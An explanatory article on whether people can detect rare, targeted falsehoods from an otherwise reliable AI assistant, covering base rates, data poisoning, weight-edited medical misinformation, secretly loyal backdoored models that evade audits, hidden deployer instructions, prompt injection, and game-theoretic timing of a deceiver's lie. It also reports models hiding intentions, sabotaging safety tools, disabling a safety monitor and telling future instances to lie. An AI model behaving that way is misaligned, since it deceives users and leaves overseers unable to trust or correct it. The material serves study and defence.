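# Can people detect rare, targeted falsehoods from an otherwise reliable AI?

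## What is a sparse targeted falsehood, and what would count as detecting one?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. People consult these programs on subjects such as medicines, contracts and savings. They mostly ask about things they don't already know, which makes false answers hard for them to spot. The difficulty depends on how the false answers are spread. One assistant might mislead its user on half of all questions, while another might give 499 sound answers and then a false one when the user asks whether a new painkiller is safe to take with a heart drug.

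The first assistant comes close to wholesale deception, in which most of what an assistant says is false or misleading. The second has produced a sparse targeted falsehood, a false answer that is rare among the assistant's answers and confined to a chosen topic, person or moment. The first assistant gives 250 times as many false answers, but its user may not be in more danger, since they have many chances to notice a falsehood when half the answers are false and only one chance when a single answer is.

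### Rarity and targeting

Rarity is measured by the base rate, the share of all answers that are false, which is 1 in 2 for the first assistant and 1 in 500 for the other. Targeting concerns where the false answers fall. Either can occur without the other. An assistant that garbles a random date once in 500 answers errs rarely but has no target. An assistant that misstates every fact about one company has a target, but its falsehoods are not rare for a journalist who covers that company.

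So the base rate depends on what the user asks as well as on the assistant. It also depends on which questions are counted. If four of the 500 questions from the user with the heart condition were about drugs, and one of those four answers was false, the base rate for drug questions was 1 in 4. Someone who knew to focus on the drug questions would have a fairly tractable problem. The user doesn't know to do this, and sees one long run of good answers.

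Targeting also changes how much harm an error can do. A random error usually affects a minor question because most questions are minor, whereas a targeted one affects a question somebody chose. Whether anyone can build an assistant that does this is a technical question, separate from whether its user would notice.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

A false answer is not necessarily a lie. According to the most widely accepted definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar states something they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Someone who sincerely reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction, when it has none, has made an honest mistake. A lie can also turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner makes up a hiding place for his comrade, and the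 comrade happens to be there.

There are also misleading truths, which philosophers call palters. In an example from the same entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but it leads John to believe that she hasn't seen her ex, when she went out with him the night before.

Applying these distinctions to an assistant requires some account of what the assistant believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The model is honest if what it says matches that belief, and accurate if the belief matches the facts. This method works only if the model has a stable belief. *The Singapore Consensus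 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as lacking a working definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that developers can condition a model to output a false statement that has little to do with its beliefs. In that case the intent, if there is any, belongs to whoever altered the model. It therefore seems best to define a sparse targeted falsehood by its falsity and its placement, and to leave the model's state of mind open, since a patient who takes the wrong painkiller faces the same harm whatever the model believed.

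Misleading truths fall just outside the definition. They are one means of covert steering, which means pushing a user towards a choice or belief without disclosing the aim, with or without false statements. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. They compared neutral instructions with instructions that gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, without telling it to mislead. Across 160 scenarios, the models seldom dropped material facts. But all 12 model configurations moved favourable facts earlier on average and described the evidence in language that suited the goal, so that a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". The experiment did not test readers, so it does not show how much this slant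 would affect an actual decision.

### Three levels of detection

"Detecting" a falsehood can mean three things. In answer-level detection, the user notices that a particular answer is false. In assistant-level detection, the user notices that the assistant is unreliable, perhaps without being able to name one false answer. In intent-level detection, the user recognises that the assistant, or somebody behind it, is trying to mislead.

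Assistant-level detection is enough against the assistant that misleads half the time. A user who realises that its answers to yes-or-no questions are no better than a coin toss can stop using it without working out which answers were misleading.

Assistant-level detection, which means judging whether the assistant is reliable overall, is almost useless against an assistant that gives one false answer in 500. That assistant is right 99.8% of the time, so a user who concludes that it is highly reliable is correct. Only answer-level detection, which means recognizing that a particular answer is false, protects this user, and it has to happen before the user acts on the answer, for example by taking a painkiller.

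Intent-level detection mainly helps a user predict later errors. After an honest slip, the next error could be on any subject, but if somebody planted the falsehood, the user should expect more on the same subject, and other users may be getting the same answer. Intent also matters for misleading truths, because a user who checks each sentence for truth will find nothing wrong. But a single false answer gives the user only weak evidence of intent. Under the coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, coders record no deception when an ordinary error would explain the response, and a contradiction alone is not enough.

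People can detect that an assistant is unreliable (assistant-level detection) without detecting that it is meant to mislead them (intent-level detection). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant and were told the correct answer after each conversation. For some students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four questions. When asked how often it had been incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, these students averaged 5.6, compared with 3.0 among students whose assistant had started with four correct answers. But they could not tell why it was wrong. They rated accidental error at 5.7 and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9, although the researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead. Even the assistant-level detection came after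 four consecutive wrong answers, each corrected right after the conversation.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for suspicion

A user who doubted everything would catch every false answer, so detection also requires accepting the true ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, covers both. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for people who oversee AI systems and try to spot their errors.

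Four outcomes are possible when a user judges an answer. Doubting a false answer is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Doubting a true answer is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection, meaning that the user correctly rejected the suspicion. (Some studies of AI advice attach the labels the other way round and call it a hit when a person follows correct advice.)

The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some amount of evidence that it is false, such as a clash with a known fact or a source that sounds invented. False answers give more evidence on average, but some true answers look more suspicious than some false ones, so the two distributions overlap. The user sets a threshold and doubts any answer whose evidence exceeds it. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, describes performance in this model as depending on how far apart the two distributions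 are and where the threshold is set.

Both quantities can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The ability to tell true from false, written d′, is Z(H) − Z(F). The threshold, written c, is −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. A higher c means the user needs more evidence before doubting a statement.

Skill and threshold can change independently. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of words contained a stated theme. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of AI help that was right 70% of the time. People who received a recommendation from the AI accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone, but the groups did not differ significantly in d′, the measure of skill. The experiment supports the general distinction between skill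 and threshold, but it measured the threshold for accepting a theme, not for suspecting an assistant.

### The same skill at two base rates

Suppose a user reads 5,000 answers from each assistant and doubts 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. This user is fairly good at telling true answers from false ones (d′ is about 1.9) but slow to suspect an answer is false (c is about 0.7).

| | Half the answers false | 1 answer in 500 false |
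|---|---|---|
| False answers | 2,500 | 10 |
| False answers doubted (hits) | 1,500 | 6 |
| False answers accepted (misses) | 1,000 | 4 |
| True answers | 2,500 | 4,990 |
| True answers doubted (false alarms) | 125 | about 250 |
| Share of doubted answers that are false | about 92% | about 2% |

The user's doubts are nearly always right with the first assistant and nearly always wrong with the second, although the user is equally able to tell false answers from true ones and has the same threshold for doubting them. The second assistant gives 499 true answers for each false one, so the user's low false alarm rate produces more doubts about true answers than their decent hit rate produces about false ones. If b is the base rate of false answers, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of doubted answers that are false is bH / [bH + (1 − b)F].

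Suspicion still has some value. A doubt multiplies the odds that an answer is false by 0.60/0.05, or 12, at either base rate. Even odds become 12 to 1, so the user can conclude that the answer is probably false. Odds of 1 to 499 become only 12 to 499, so the answer is still probably true. At that lower base rate, suspicion is not enough reason to disbelieve an answer, but it can still help the user choose which answers to check. The user would make about 43 checks for each falsehood found, and four in ten falsehoods would never prompt a check. Someone whose checks keep finding nothing wrong has a fair reason to stop making them.

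Raising the threshold for doubt does not solve the user's problem. If the same person doubted only one true answer in 1,000, the share of false answers they doubted would fall to about 12%, under the standard assumption of two bell curves of equal width. About 19% of their doubts would be right.

Polygraph screening for spies has the same base-rate problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supported. At a threshold that caught 8 of the spies, 1,606 people failed the test. At a threshold that fewer people failed, there were 41 failures, but only 2 were spies and the other 8 spies passed. The report's appendix *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* shows the effect of the base rate alone. When the same test is set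 to catch 80% of the guilty, there is about one false alarm for every five correct detections if half the people tested are guilty, but 208 false alarms for each correct detection if 1 in 1,000 is guilty.

The 60% and 5% in the example are invented and probably overstate the user's ability to detect falsehoods. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos. When people had already reached an answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If keeping their answer counts as doubting the AI, d′ is about 0.4, and each doubt multiplies the odds that the AI's answer is false by 1.2, compared with 12 in the example. The comparison is rough because it covers only cases of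 open disagreement, and people may have kept their answers out of stubbornness. If only 1 in 500 answers were false, such weak doubt would give the user almost no information about whether a particular answer was false.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Doubting an assistant's advice does not protect a person who follows it anyway. Reliance means acting on an assistant's answer or adopting it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that each can occur without the other, since a person may trust a system highly without having assessed its advice, or may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but still used it heavily because they had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

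People's stated trust in an AI only loosely tracks how often they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. Jones and colleagues found a sharper split between ratings and behavior when they repeated their experiment without telling participants which answers had been correct. Participants rated an assistant that had been wrong four times running as somewhat more often incorrect than one that had been right four times (4.0 against 3.0). Yet on the next question they adopted its answer 89% of the time, against 90% for the other assistant. Judging by the ratings alone, these participants would have seemed partly on their guard. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that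 records of real conversations show what users typed next but mostly leave out what they believed or went on to do.

Designers generally aim for what Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, call appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance. One common measure is calibration, the match between how much a user relies on an assistant and how often it is right. If an assistant deceives users most of the time, calibration is most of the protection they need, because a calibrated user relies very little on a source that is usually wrong.

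Calibration helps much less with sparse falsehoods, because it is an average. Suppose an assistant is right 499 times in 500, and a user follows 499 of every 500 answers. The user is perfectly calibrated, but if they choose which answer to reject at random, they have a 1 in 500 chance of rejecting the false one. A user can therefore be well calibrated to a very accurate assistant without any ability to detect which answers are false, and an experiment that measures only calibration cannot show whether anyone would have questioned the advice about the painkiller.

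## How could an assistant be right almost everywhere and wrong where someone wants it to be?

Someone who wants an assistant to give a false answer about one painkiller and sound answers about everything else could interfere at several points. They could change the huge collection of text the model learns from, or change its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned and determine how it responds. They could also change the written instructions a company gives the model, which users rarely see, or the web pages that many assistants search and draw on. Different people have access to each of these. A model might also mislead people on certain subjects without anyone interfering, because of aims it acquired in training.

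| Route | Who could use it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Anyone whose text reaches the training set | A website or a data contractor's job, but no access to the model |
| Edited weights | The developer, a thief, or anyone who republishes an open model | A copy of the weights, and users who adopt the altered copy |
| Hidden instructions | The company that deploys the assistant, or one of its staff | Control over the instructions |
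| Planted web pages | Anyone who can publish online | A page that the assistant finds and uses |
| A model's own aims | Nobody | Nothing, since the aims would arise in training |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, such as a code phrase, a person's name or a certain kind of user. It can get into a model through its training data or a change to its weights.

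### Poisoned training data

Much training text comes from the public web, where strangers can add to it. Large models once seemed partly protected by their size. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, say 0.1%, the amount of poisoned text needed would grow with the training set and soon become impractical for a large model.

The number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For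 the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

But the poisoned models produced gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, which any user would notice. The researchers saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and with one that made a model comply with harmful requests. None of these experiments planted a false fact. The language-switching backdoor also faded slowly when training continued on clean text. A false claim about a well-known drug might need many more documents than gibberish does, because the model would also learn from all the true statements about that drug. A false claim about a new drug that few people have written about would need fewer.

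*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that developers use for training, and found that replacing 0.001% of the text with medical misinformation was enough to produce models more likely to pass on medical errors.

### Edited weights

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can change its facts directly. *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration. The researchers altered about 1% of the weights of GPT-J, an open model, to insert false medical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar (it treats high blood sugar). They tested 1,038 such statements. GPT-J gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one in 2.4% of cases before the change. After it, the figure was 99.7%, or 95.0%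 when the researchers reworded the prompt. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, stayed at 7.82.

The 99.7% figure is probably higher than the rate at which a user would have encountered the falsehood, because it only compares two probabilities. When GPT-J wrote freely about the subject, its text was closer in meaning to the false statement about 80% of the time. The published version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), also reports a test of Llama 3, a newer model, with false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The altered model's answers differed from the original's on 36% of the questions.

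Inserting a falsehood also slightly changes what the model says about related topics. After the researchers inserted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model brought up genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. This spread could give an attentive user more chances to notice something odd, but it also means that a suspicious user who rephrases the question will often get the same false answer.

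An attacker who edits an open model still has to get people to use it. Han and colleagues considered hospitals, which may prefer to run an open model on their own machines to protect patients' privacy, and may download a version that another group has modified and uploaded. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the downloaded weights with that of the original would reveal tampering, unless the developer had already altered the original.

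### Slant and loyalty tied to a name

A model can also favour a person or a company without stating anything false. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, gave an early account of this, which they called "model spinning". They built models that, for example, wrote a positive summary of any news article that mentioned a chosen name and summarised other articles normally. Any article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can pick a flattering one and still score well, whereas earlier backdoors made models produce plainly wrong outputs, such as a wrong label for an image. The altered models shifted their outputs 20–30% towards the chosen slant while largely keeping their scores on standard quality measures.

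The models of 2021 were far weaker than today's assistants, but recent work has produced more elaborate behaviour with a similarly narrow target. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and was considering violence or sabotage that would benefit this politician, the model was supposed to encourage it, and otherwise to behave like an ordinary assistant.

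The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians and at most 2.5% of those that involved the right politician but lacked the condition. In ordinary conversations, the altered models behaved almost exactly like the originals. Training doesn't always produce this precision. In a version the researchers trained for comparison, the loyalty also appeared in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians.

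Lamerton and Roger then tried five techniques for finding the loyalty by questioning the models. When the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, none of the techniques found it. Knowing the condition that set it off did not help either. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most succeeded in far fewer.

This failure may partly reflect a fragile backdoor. Even when an automated auditor was given both the politician's identity and the condition, the loyalty appeared in only 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models, and an unaltered small model sometimes produced replies that also looked loyal. A backdoor that often fails to appear for an informed auditor might also fail with some of its intended users. The behaviour was also harmful encouragement, which is much easier to notice than a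 wrong dose. Still, the experiment does establish that a model can reserve a behaviour for one person's benefit and show almost no sign of it elsewhere.

### Hidden instructions from the company that deploys the model

Changing an assistant's instructions takes much less skill than altering its weights. Companies that deploy assistants usually give them written instructions, many of which are harmless and concern tone or length. An instruction can be as narrow as an English sentence can express, and it can take effect immediately.

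A case at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, came to light in October 2026. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) described text in WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. Some of it told an AI not to recommend a data protection regulator to users who couldn't delete their accounts. Another note told it not to cite data protection law once a user had mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe says that users can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them that right.

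*WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes appeared on 80 of the 545 help pages. Journalists confirmed the instructions in archived copies of the pages, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), which relayed reporting by Wired. A WhatsApp spokesman told Wired that the notes were meant for the company's support chatbot and that a bug had made them public. He said the company wanted the chatbot to advise people on WhatsApp's features and not on the law. The notes were gone by 18 October.

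These reported instructions didn't require the bot to state a falsehood. A user who asked how to get a locked account deleted might never have been told about the regulator. This is covert steering by omission, and outsiders learned of it because of a publishing mistake. A user could have compared the bot's answers with the privacy policy, but someone who doesn't know that a regulator exists has little reason to do so.

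Instructions can also make a model give dangerous advice when they come from someone other than the deploying company. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models to test whether instructions inserted by an outsider could make the models recommend unsafe treatments. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of the most harmful scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide in pregnancy. No real patients took part, so the study did not test whether anyone would have believed the advice.

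### Planted web pages

An attacker can get an assistant that searches the web to repeat a falsehood without touching its weights or instructions, by publishing something that the assistant finds and uses. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit*, reported on research in which short comments by ordinary users on sites such as Reddit swayed AI search. An attacker can also plant text in documents that people give to an assistant. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions for AI tools in court filings. When lawyers tested this trick themselves, some models pointed out the hidden text and others didn't.

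Assistants have done fairly well against the best-known attempts to mislead them. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six popular chatbots for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They asked each chatbot two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral and the other assumed the falsehood, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time, and they let it pass unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both the chatbots and the first page of results, but still debunked a majority of the narratives.

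This is good evidence against the idea that anyone with enough web pages can make an assistant say anything. It is weaker evidence about rare, targeted falsehoods, because the test included only falsehoods that someone had already noticed and NewsGuard had fact-checked. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whose work NPR describes, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A planted claim about an obscure company or a new medicine would fit those conditions much better than one about a famous monastery.

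When a falsehood comes from planted pages, users often have a source they can check, because assistants often cite their sources. When NPR's researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, so a user who looked for it would have found nothing. Its answer included a warning about the lack of official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

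### A model with aims of its own

A model might also mislead people because training gave it goals that nobody intended. It would not need anyone's help to do this, and its false answers might cluster around subjects relevant to those goals, such as its own safety tests.

There is some evidence that models conceal things without anyone having planned it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental Anthropic model that began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. Pearl's *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (2026) reports that they included a made-up citation and a model telling future instances of itself to lie. In a study designed to look for harmful behaviour, Anthropic (2026) found it in simulations with frontier models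 from several companies.

These are mostly cases of a model concealing something during a task. Answering honestly for months and then lying on one subject would be harder, because the model would have to keep its behaviour consistent across many separate conversations. The evidence for this route is therefore more indirect than for the others.

### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss a narrow change

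An accuracy test averages over many questions, so a narrow change barely moves the score. If one answer in a test of 1,000 questions goes from right to wrong, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, and most tests would not include the altered question at all. Perplexity has the same weakness, which is why GPT-J's stayed at 7.82. The usual scores for summaries can also miss a slant, because they measure how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote, not whether it is truthful or fair.

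Testing works better when the tester knows where to look. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a way to detect a spun model, but it requires a list of names that might trigger the slant. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a possible beneficiary and a possible condition, but point out that the number of tests soon becomes impractical. With 100 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 test conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations to look for this one kind of loyalty.

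A developer can also inspect the training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, Lamerton and Roger had another model rate how concerning 100 sampled conversations were, and five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was poisoned, which would still have been enough to prompt an investigation. But screening has limits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that, in small models, poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting data.

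Users can't do any of this, because they can't see the training data or the weights and they ask far too few questions to search for a hidden condition. Examining a model's internal workings might find what questioning misses, but that also requires access that only the developer has or can grant.

### Where one false answer could be catastrophic

A single false answer is most dangerous when the person who receives it can act on it alone, has no time to check it and cannot undo the result.

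Han and colleagues give the example of a model that gives double the correct maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which could cause serious liver damage. They note that busy clinicians may not have time to check its answer against the guidelines. If many hospitals use the same altered model, they may all get the same wrong dose, and a long time could pass before anyone connects the cases.

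For security staff, the critical answer may be a simple yes, because an assistant that wrongly approves a piece of code may give an intruder access that lasts long after the conversation. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported in August 2026 that a model had created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. In one of Anthropic's audits of test models with a hidden goal of sabotage, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead disabled the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour. Anyone relying on that monitor afterwards would have seen no warnings and might have assumed all was well.

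An assistant's concealed loyalty would matter most when officials ask it whether an order is lawful or a report of an attack is genuine, and may have to act on the answer within the hour. Lamerton and Roger ran their experiment partly because other researchers had argued that AI systems secretly loyal to the head of an institution could help that person seize power.

Someone who planted a false answer for a particular moment would have good reason to leave every other answer correct, since earlier mistakes could make the user suspicious.

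## How much does a clean record prove about the next answer?

By the time the user with the heart condition asks about a painkiller, they have seen the assistant give hundreds of sound answers. Most people would take this track record as a reason to believe the next answer. How strong that reason is depends on how a dishonest source would have behaved up to that point.

The simplest case is a source that lies at random. Suppose a liar gives a false answer with probability p each time, and an honest source never does. The user starts with some odds that the source is a liar. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its probability if the source is a liar, divided by its probability if the source is honest. A true answer has probability 1 − p from a liar and 1 from an honest source, so each verified true answer multiplies the odds by 1 − p, and n of them multiply the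 odds by (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a lying AI gives false answers half the time, ten answers verified as true cut the odds that the AI is a liar about a thousandfold. A user who began with even odds can stop worrying about this kind of liar. If only 1 answer in 1,000 is false, a hundred true answers cut the odds by about 9.5%. Halving them would take about 700 true answers, and cutting them a thousandfold would take about 6,900.

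The formula applies only to answers the user has verified. An answer that sounded right adds very little, because a well-made falsehood would sound right too. Honest assistants also make mistakes, which weakens the evidence further. If an honest assistant errs at rate e, each true answer multiplies the odds by (1 − p)/(1 − e), which is closer to 1. When p and e are equal, counting true answers gives no evidence about which kind of assistant the user has.

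If a source lies at random in 1 answer out of 1,000, the next answer is 99.9% likely to be true, whether or not the user has worked out what kind of source it is.

### How many answers would a user have to check?

If a random liar answers falsely with probability p, the chance that n randomly chosen checks all miss its falsehoods is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, a user needs about 3/p checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

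| Share of answers that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting one | Answers in all, if the user checks 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 500 | about 1,500 | about 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 300,000 |

Someone who asks 20 questions a day would need 41 years to reach 300,000 answers. By then the assistant would have given about 300 false answers, and the user would have checked about three of them. These figures also assume that checking a false answer always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the figures double.

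If a user checks 100 answers and finds none false, they can rule out only error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. One false answer in 500 is a rate of 0.2%, well below that limit, so the checks don't rule it out.

If 3,000 people each check one answer and pool their results, they learn as much in an afternoon as one person who checks 3,000 answers. But this works only if the falsehoods are spread across everyone's answers.

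### When the falsehood lies outside the sample

A sparse targeted falsehood is confined to certain questions. In the earlier example, four of the user's 500 questions were about drugs, and one of those four answers was false. Suppose that the planted falsehood affects only drug questions, and that the user verifies the other 496 answers. This assistant would answer all 496 correctly, just as an honest one would, so each check multiplies the odds by exactly 1. After 496 checks, the user knows no more than before about whether the drug answers are safe.

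If one drug answer in four is false, checking 11 drug answers gives a 95% chance of finding a falsehood. Checking answers at random would take about 1,500 checks to reach the same chance. But this user never asks 11 drug questions, and may act on the first answer.

Other kinds of targeting defeat even a tester who knows the topic. If the false answer appears only for one person, everybody else who asks about the same painkiller gets the truth, so pooling their checks reveals nothing wrong. If it appears only at a certain moment, such as during an emergency, every check before that moment comes back clean. The record is still good evidence about the kinds of question that people tested. To rely on it for the next answer, a user has to assume that the new case resembles the tested ones, but whoever chose the target may have chosen it because it differs from them.

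### An enemy with a reason to tell the truth

A model in which lies occur at random is also a poor fit for someone who chooses when to lie. The economist Joel Sobel studied this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In the basic game, a sender knows a fact that a receiver needs for a decision, and reports it truthfully or falsely. The receiver acts on the report and then learns the truth. They play several rounds, some of which matter more than others. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who gains when the receiver loses. The receiver doesn't know which, and has to judge from whether earlier reports were true.

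Friends tell the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy. The receiver then ignores everything the enemy reports, so an enemy who lies now can't mislead the receiver later. Sobel writes that people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and that they sometimes gain by exploiting that reputation. An enemy does best to tell the truth while the important rounds are still to come, and to lie when the current round matters more than whatever remains.

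A two-round game illustrates this with numbers. In each round, the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The receiver guesses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared distance between the guess and the truth, multiplied by the round's importance. An enemy sender gains whatever the receiver loses. Suppose the receiver is 80% sure that the sender is a friend, and the second round is five times as important as the first.

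- If the enemy lies at once to a receiver who expects the truth, the receiver loses 1 in the first round. In the second, the receiver ignores the report, names 0.5 and loses 0.25 × 5, or 1.25. The enemy gains 2.25 in all.
- If the enemy tells the truth first, the receiver loses nothing in the first round and is still 80% sure in the second. The receiver hedges by naming a number 0.2 away from the report, which is 0.8 away from the truth, and loses 0.64 × 5. The enemy gains 3.2.

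So the enemy waits, but if the two rounds were equally important, an enemy would lie in the first round about four times in five, even after the receiver had allowed for the temptation to lie early.

In the version where the enemy waits, the receiver is 80% sure that the sender is a friend both before and after the first report. This is correct, because a friend and an enemy would both have told the truth, so the odds are again multiplied by 1. A record of true reports is evidence that the sender is a friend only to the extent that some enemies would have lied by now. The receiver in this game can hedge against the remaining 20% by naming a number in between, but a patient has to either take the painkiller or not.

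*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) explains that when two players' interests are known to be opposed and messages don't themselves affect payoffs, game theory predicts that the receiver will ignore the sender. Any message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would then stop sending useful messages. Yet deception is common and often works. One explanation is that the receiver may be uncertain whether the sender is a friend or an enemy, as in Sobel's model, and ignoring every report would mean losing a friend's good advice. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) found that malevolent senders in a repeated game of this type used the tactic of telling the truth until the key round and then lying roughly a quarter of the time, and that it earned them more than the other strategies observed.

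Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. *Political Correctness* describes an adviser who shares the decision maker's aims but worries about seeming biased. This adviser has an incentive to say whatever a biased adviser would not, whether or not it is true. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. By the same logic, a company worried about seeming to favor a drug maker might have its AI assistant understate the benefits of a good drug.

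### When to spend a secret advantage

In Sobel's model, a single lie always ends the enemy's credibility. Real deceptions can survive being used, and they can also be discovered before they are used. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, had already addressed both possibilities for double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons. Each of these can surprise an opponent, but using it risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it on the current event or keep it for a more important one.

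Axelrod illustrated the choice with a dice game. The roll stands for the importance of the current event, and the player pays to stay in the game while waiting for a good roll. A player who acts on any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more wins $8.25 on average, the best result, while waiting for a six loses $3 because the waiting costs too much. The best policy is therefore to act when the stakes reach a certain level and otherwise wait. Axelrod proved that a threshold rule like this is optimal in his model, although it need not be in a broader class of models.

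Axelrod later extended the idea to attacks on computer systems with Rumen Iliev. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, describe a secret resource by two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work if the owner leaves it alone. The owner knows the current stakes, s, and knows how often stakes of each size occur, but not when the next important event will come. The value of the resource to an owner who acts whenever the stakes reach a threshold T is:

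V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w (P − S)]

Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The discount rate w makes future gains count for less. The numerator is the average gain per period. In the denominator, 1 − wP accounts for what the owner loses just from time passing, and the other term accounts for the extra risk of exposure from using the resource.

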